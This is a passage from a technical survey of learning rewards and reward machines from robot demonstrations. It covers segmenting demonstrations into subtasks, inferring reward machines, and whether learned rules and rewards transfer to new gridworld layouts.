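This comparison is uneven because the user's rules already include instructions to reach the goal and avoid obstacles, while causal-entropy IRL had to infer both from the demonstrations. Transfer is also limited. The learned reward belongs to particular cells, so Puranic and colleagues require any new map to be the same size as the old one. The robot still checks the safety rules while it learns on the new map, which gives it some protection if the obstacles have moved.

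### Splitting demonstrations into subtasks

In *SWIRL*, Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) divide a task into segments at changes in the robot's motion that occur consistently across demonstrations, then learn a separate reward for each segment. As in their related method HIRL, the robot remembers which segments it has completed.

The journal version of *SWIRL* tests transfer with a simulated parking task. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers changed the car so that turning right also made it accelerate, and gave each method 500 practice runs. A policy copied from the demonstrations had parked the original car successfully 95% of the time but never parked the altered one, while the inverse reinforcement learning methods did better after the change.

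This approach suits tasks with a fixed sequence, such as parking. It fits the drying rule poorly because that rule applies only if the robot gets wet. If the robot stays dry in some demonstrations, the visit to a drying tile is not common to all of them, and the method has no basis for treating it as a subtask.

### Inferring reward machines

A reward machine can represent both the order of a task's steps and degrees of success. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that a learner that has one can plan with standard algorithms such as Q-learning. Inferring the machine from behaviour alone is harder.

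Topper and colleagues start with a random machine and repeatedly change some of its moves and rewards. They usually keep changes that make the expert's actions more probable, but sometimes accept worse ones to avoid getting stuck. They also favour simple machines, in which most events give no reward and leave the memory unchanged.

The method was tested on the wet-robot task and two coffee-delivery tasks. In one of the coffee tasks, delivering weak coffee earned a reward of 1 and strong coffee earned 2.

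| Task | Demonstrated episodes | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge without being wet | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver weak or strong coffee | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner could outperform the expert because the expert's actions were noisy, while the learner planned optimally with the inferred reward. This method needed far more demonstrations than the searches for yes-or-no rules did, though its candidates were also much more varied. The learner knew the number of memory states and the possible reward values in advance, and Topper and colleagues tested it only on the original grids.

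In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer the memory more directly. If an agent acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must have led to different memory states. A logic solver finds the smallest reward machine that puts the two histories in every such pair into different memory states, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then assigns the rewards.

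Histories of a limited length are provably enough to find a machine that reproduces the agent's behaviour. The sufficient length is the number of environment states times the square of the largest allowed number of memory states. For a robot patrolling four rooms on a 16-cell grid, with four memory states, this is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. In practice, six steps were enough to recover the true memory structure.

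The proof assumes access to the agent's exact action probabilities after every history, not just a finite set of demonstrations. Even then, more than one machine may fit the agent's behaviour. In one task, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, while avoiding a forbidden third. More than 1,000 machines with four memory states fitted its behaviour. Once the robot had succeeded or failed, no action could change its reward, so it moved at random either way, and its behaviour did not show which had happened.

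The guarantee also holds only in the training environment. Two machines that produce the same behaviour on one map may produce different behaviour on another, as may two rewards that differ by potential shaping. A machine with the right memory is therefore not enough for transfer if its rewards are wrong.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also infers which states trigger a change of memory, so nobody has to label the rooms or tiles. This makes the method easier to apply but can make transfer harder, because the learned labels belong to individual states. A label for the cell where a charger used to be does not help the robot recognise a charger elsewhere.

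### What survives a new layout

If the robot can recognise lava, water and chargers, a rule about them keeps its meaning when they move. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that "avoid lava" corresponds to a different set of paths in each environment. On the grid with a missing charger, every path through lava would break the rule, so a planner maximising the chance of success would take the safe route, however long, if the robot could finish it in time. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that their learned rule is robust to this change but do not report testing it on the altered grid.

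The rule gives no guidance when success is impossible. Suppose the safe route takes ten steps but the robot has only eight. Every path then fails, so crossing lava is no worse than standing still. Likewise, if wind pushes the robot onto lava, it has already broken the rule and has no reason to avoid lava for the rest of the run. A separate penalty for each lava tile would still discourage crossing lava in both situations.

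The learner may also infer the wrong rule. In the corridor with a key on the left and a door on the right, the intended rule is to fetch the key before going to the door. Every demonstration from that layout also satisfies the rule "go straight to the left end, then straight to the right end". Suppose random actions satisfy the intended rule 10% of the time and the accidental one 1% of the time. After five demonstrations, the score favours the accidental rule by 100,000 to 1, because demonstrations count as stronger evidence for a rule that random actions satisfy less often.

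Demonstrations from a second layout can correct this mistake. Suppose five more demonstrations, with the key on the right, all satisfy the intended rule and break the accidental one. If the random success rates are the same in both layouts, the pooled score now favours the intended rule by about 970 to 1.

Yes-or-no rules are also unsuitable for many trade-offs. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that such a rule cannot directly express "run as fast as possible", but suggest that a rule to win a race can produce the same behaviour if the runner might lose at any step. With a 5% chance of losing per step, running faster improves the chance of winning, since a runner who needs ten steps wins 60% of the time and one who needs twenty wins 36%.

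This does not help with a taxi driver who would accept a hard left turn to save a minute but not to save five seconds. A rule could list the acceptable routes on one map, but a new road would require a new list. Reward weights or a reward machine can express the trade-off directly if the numbers are right. In the coffee task, for example, how much further a robot should walk for strong coffee depends on how much more strong coffee is worth than weak coffee. Topper and colleagues supplied the possible values in advance.
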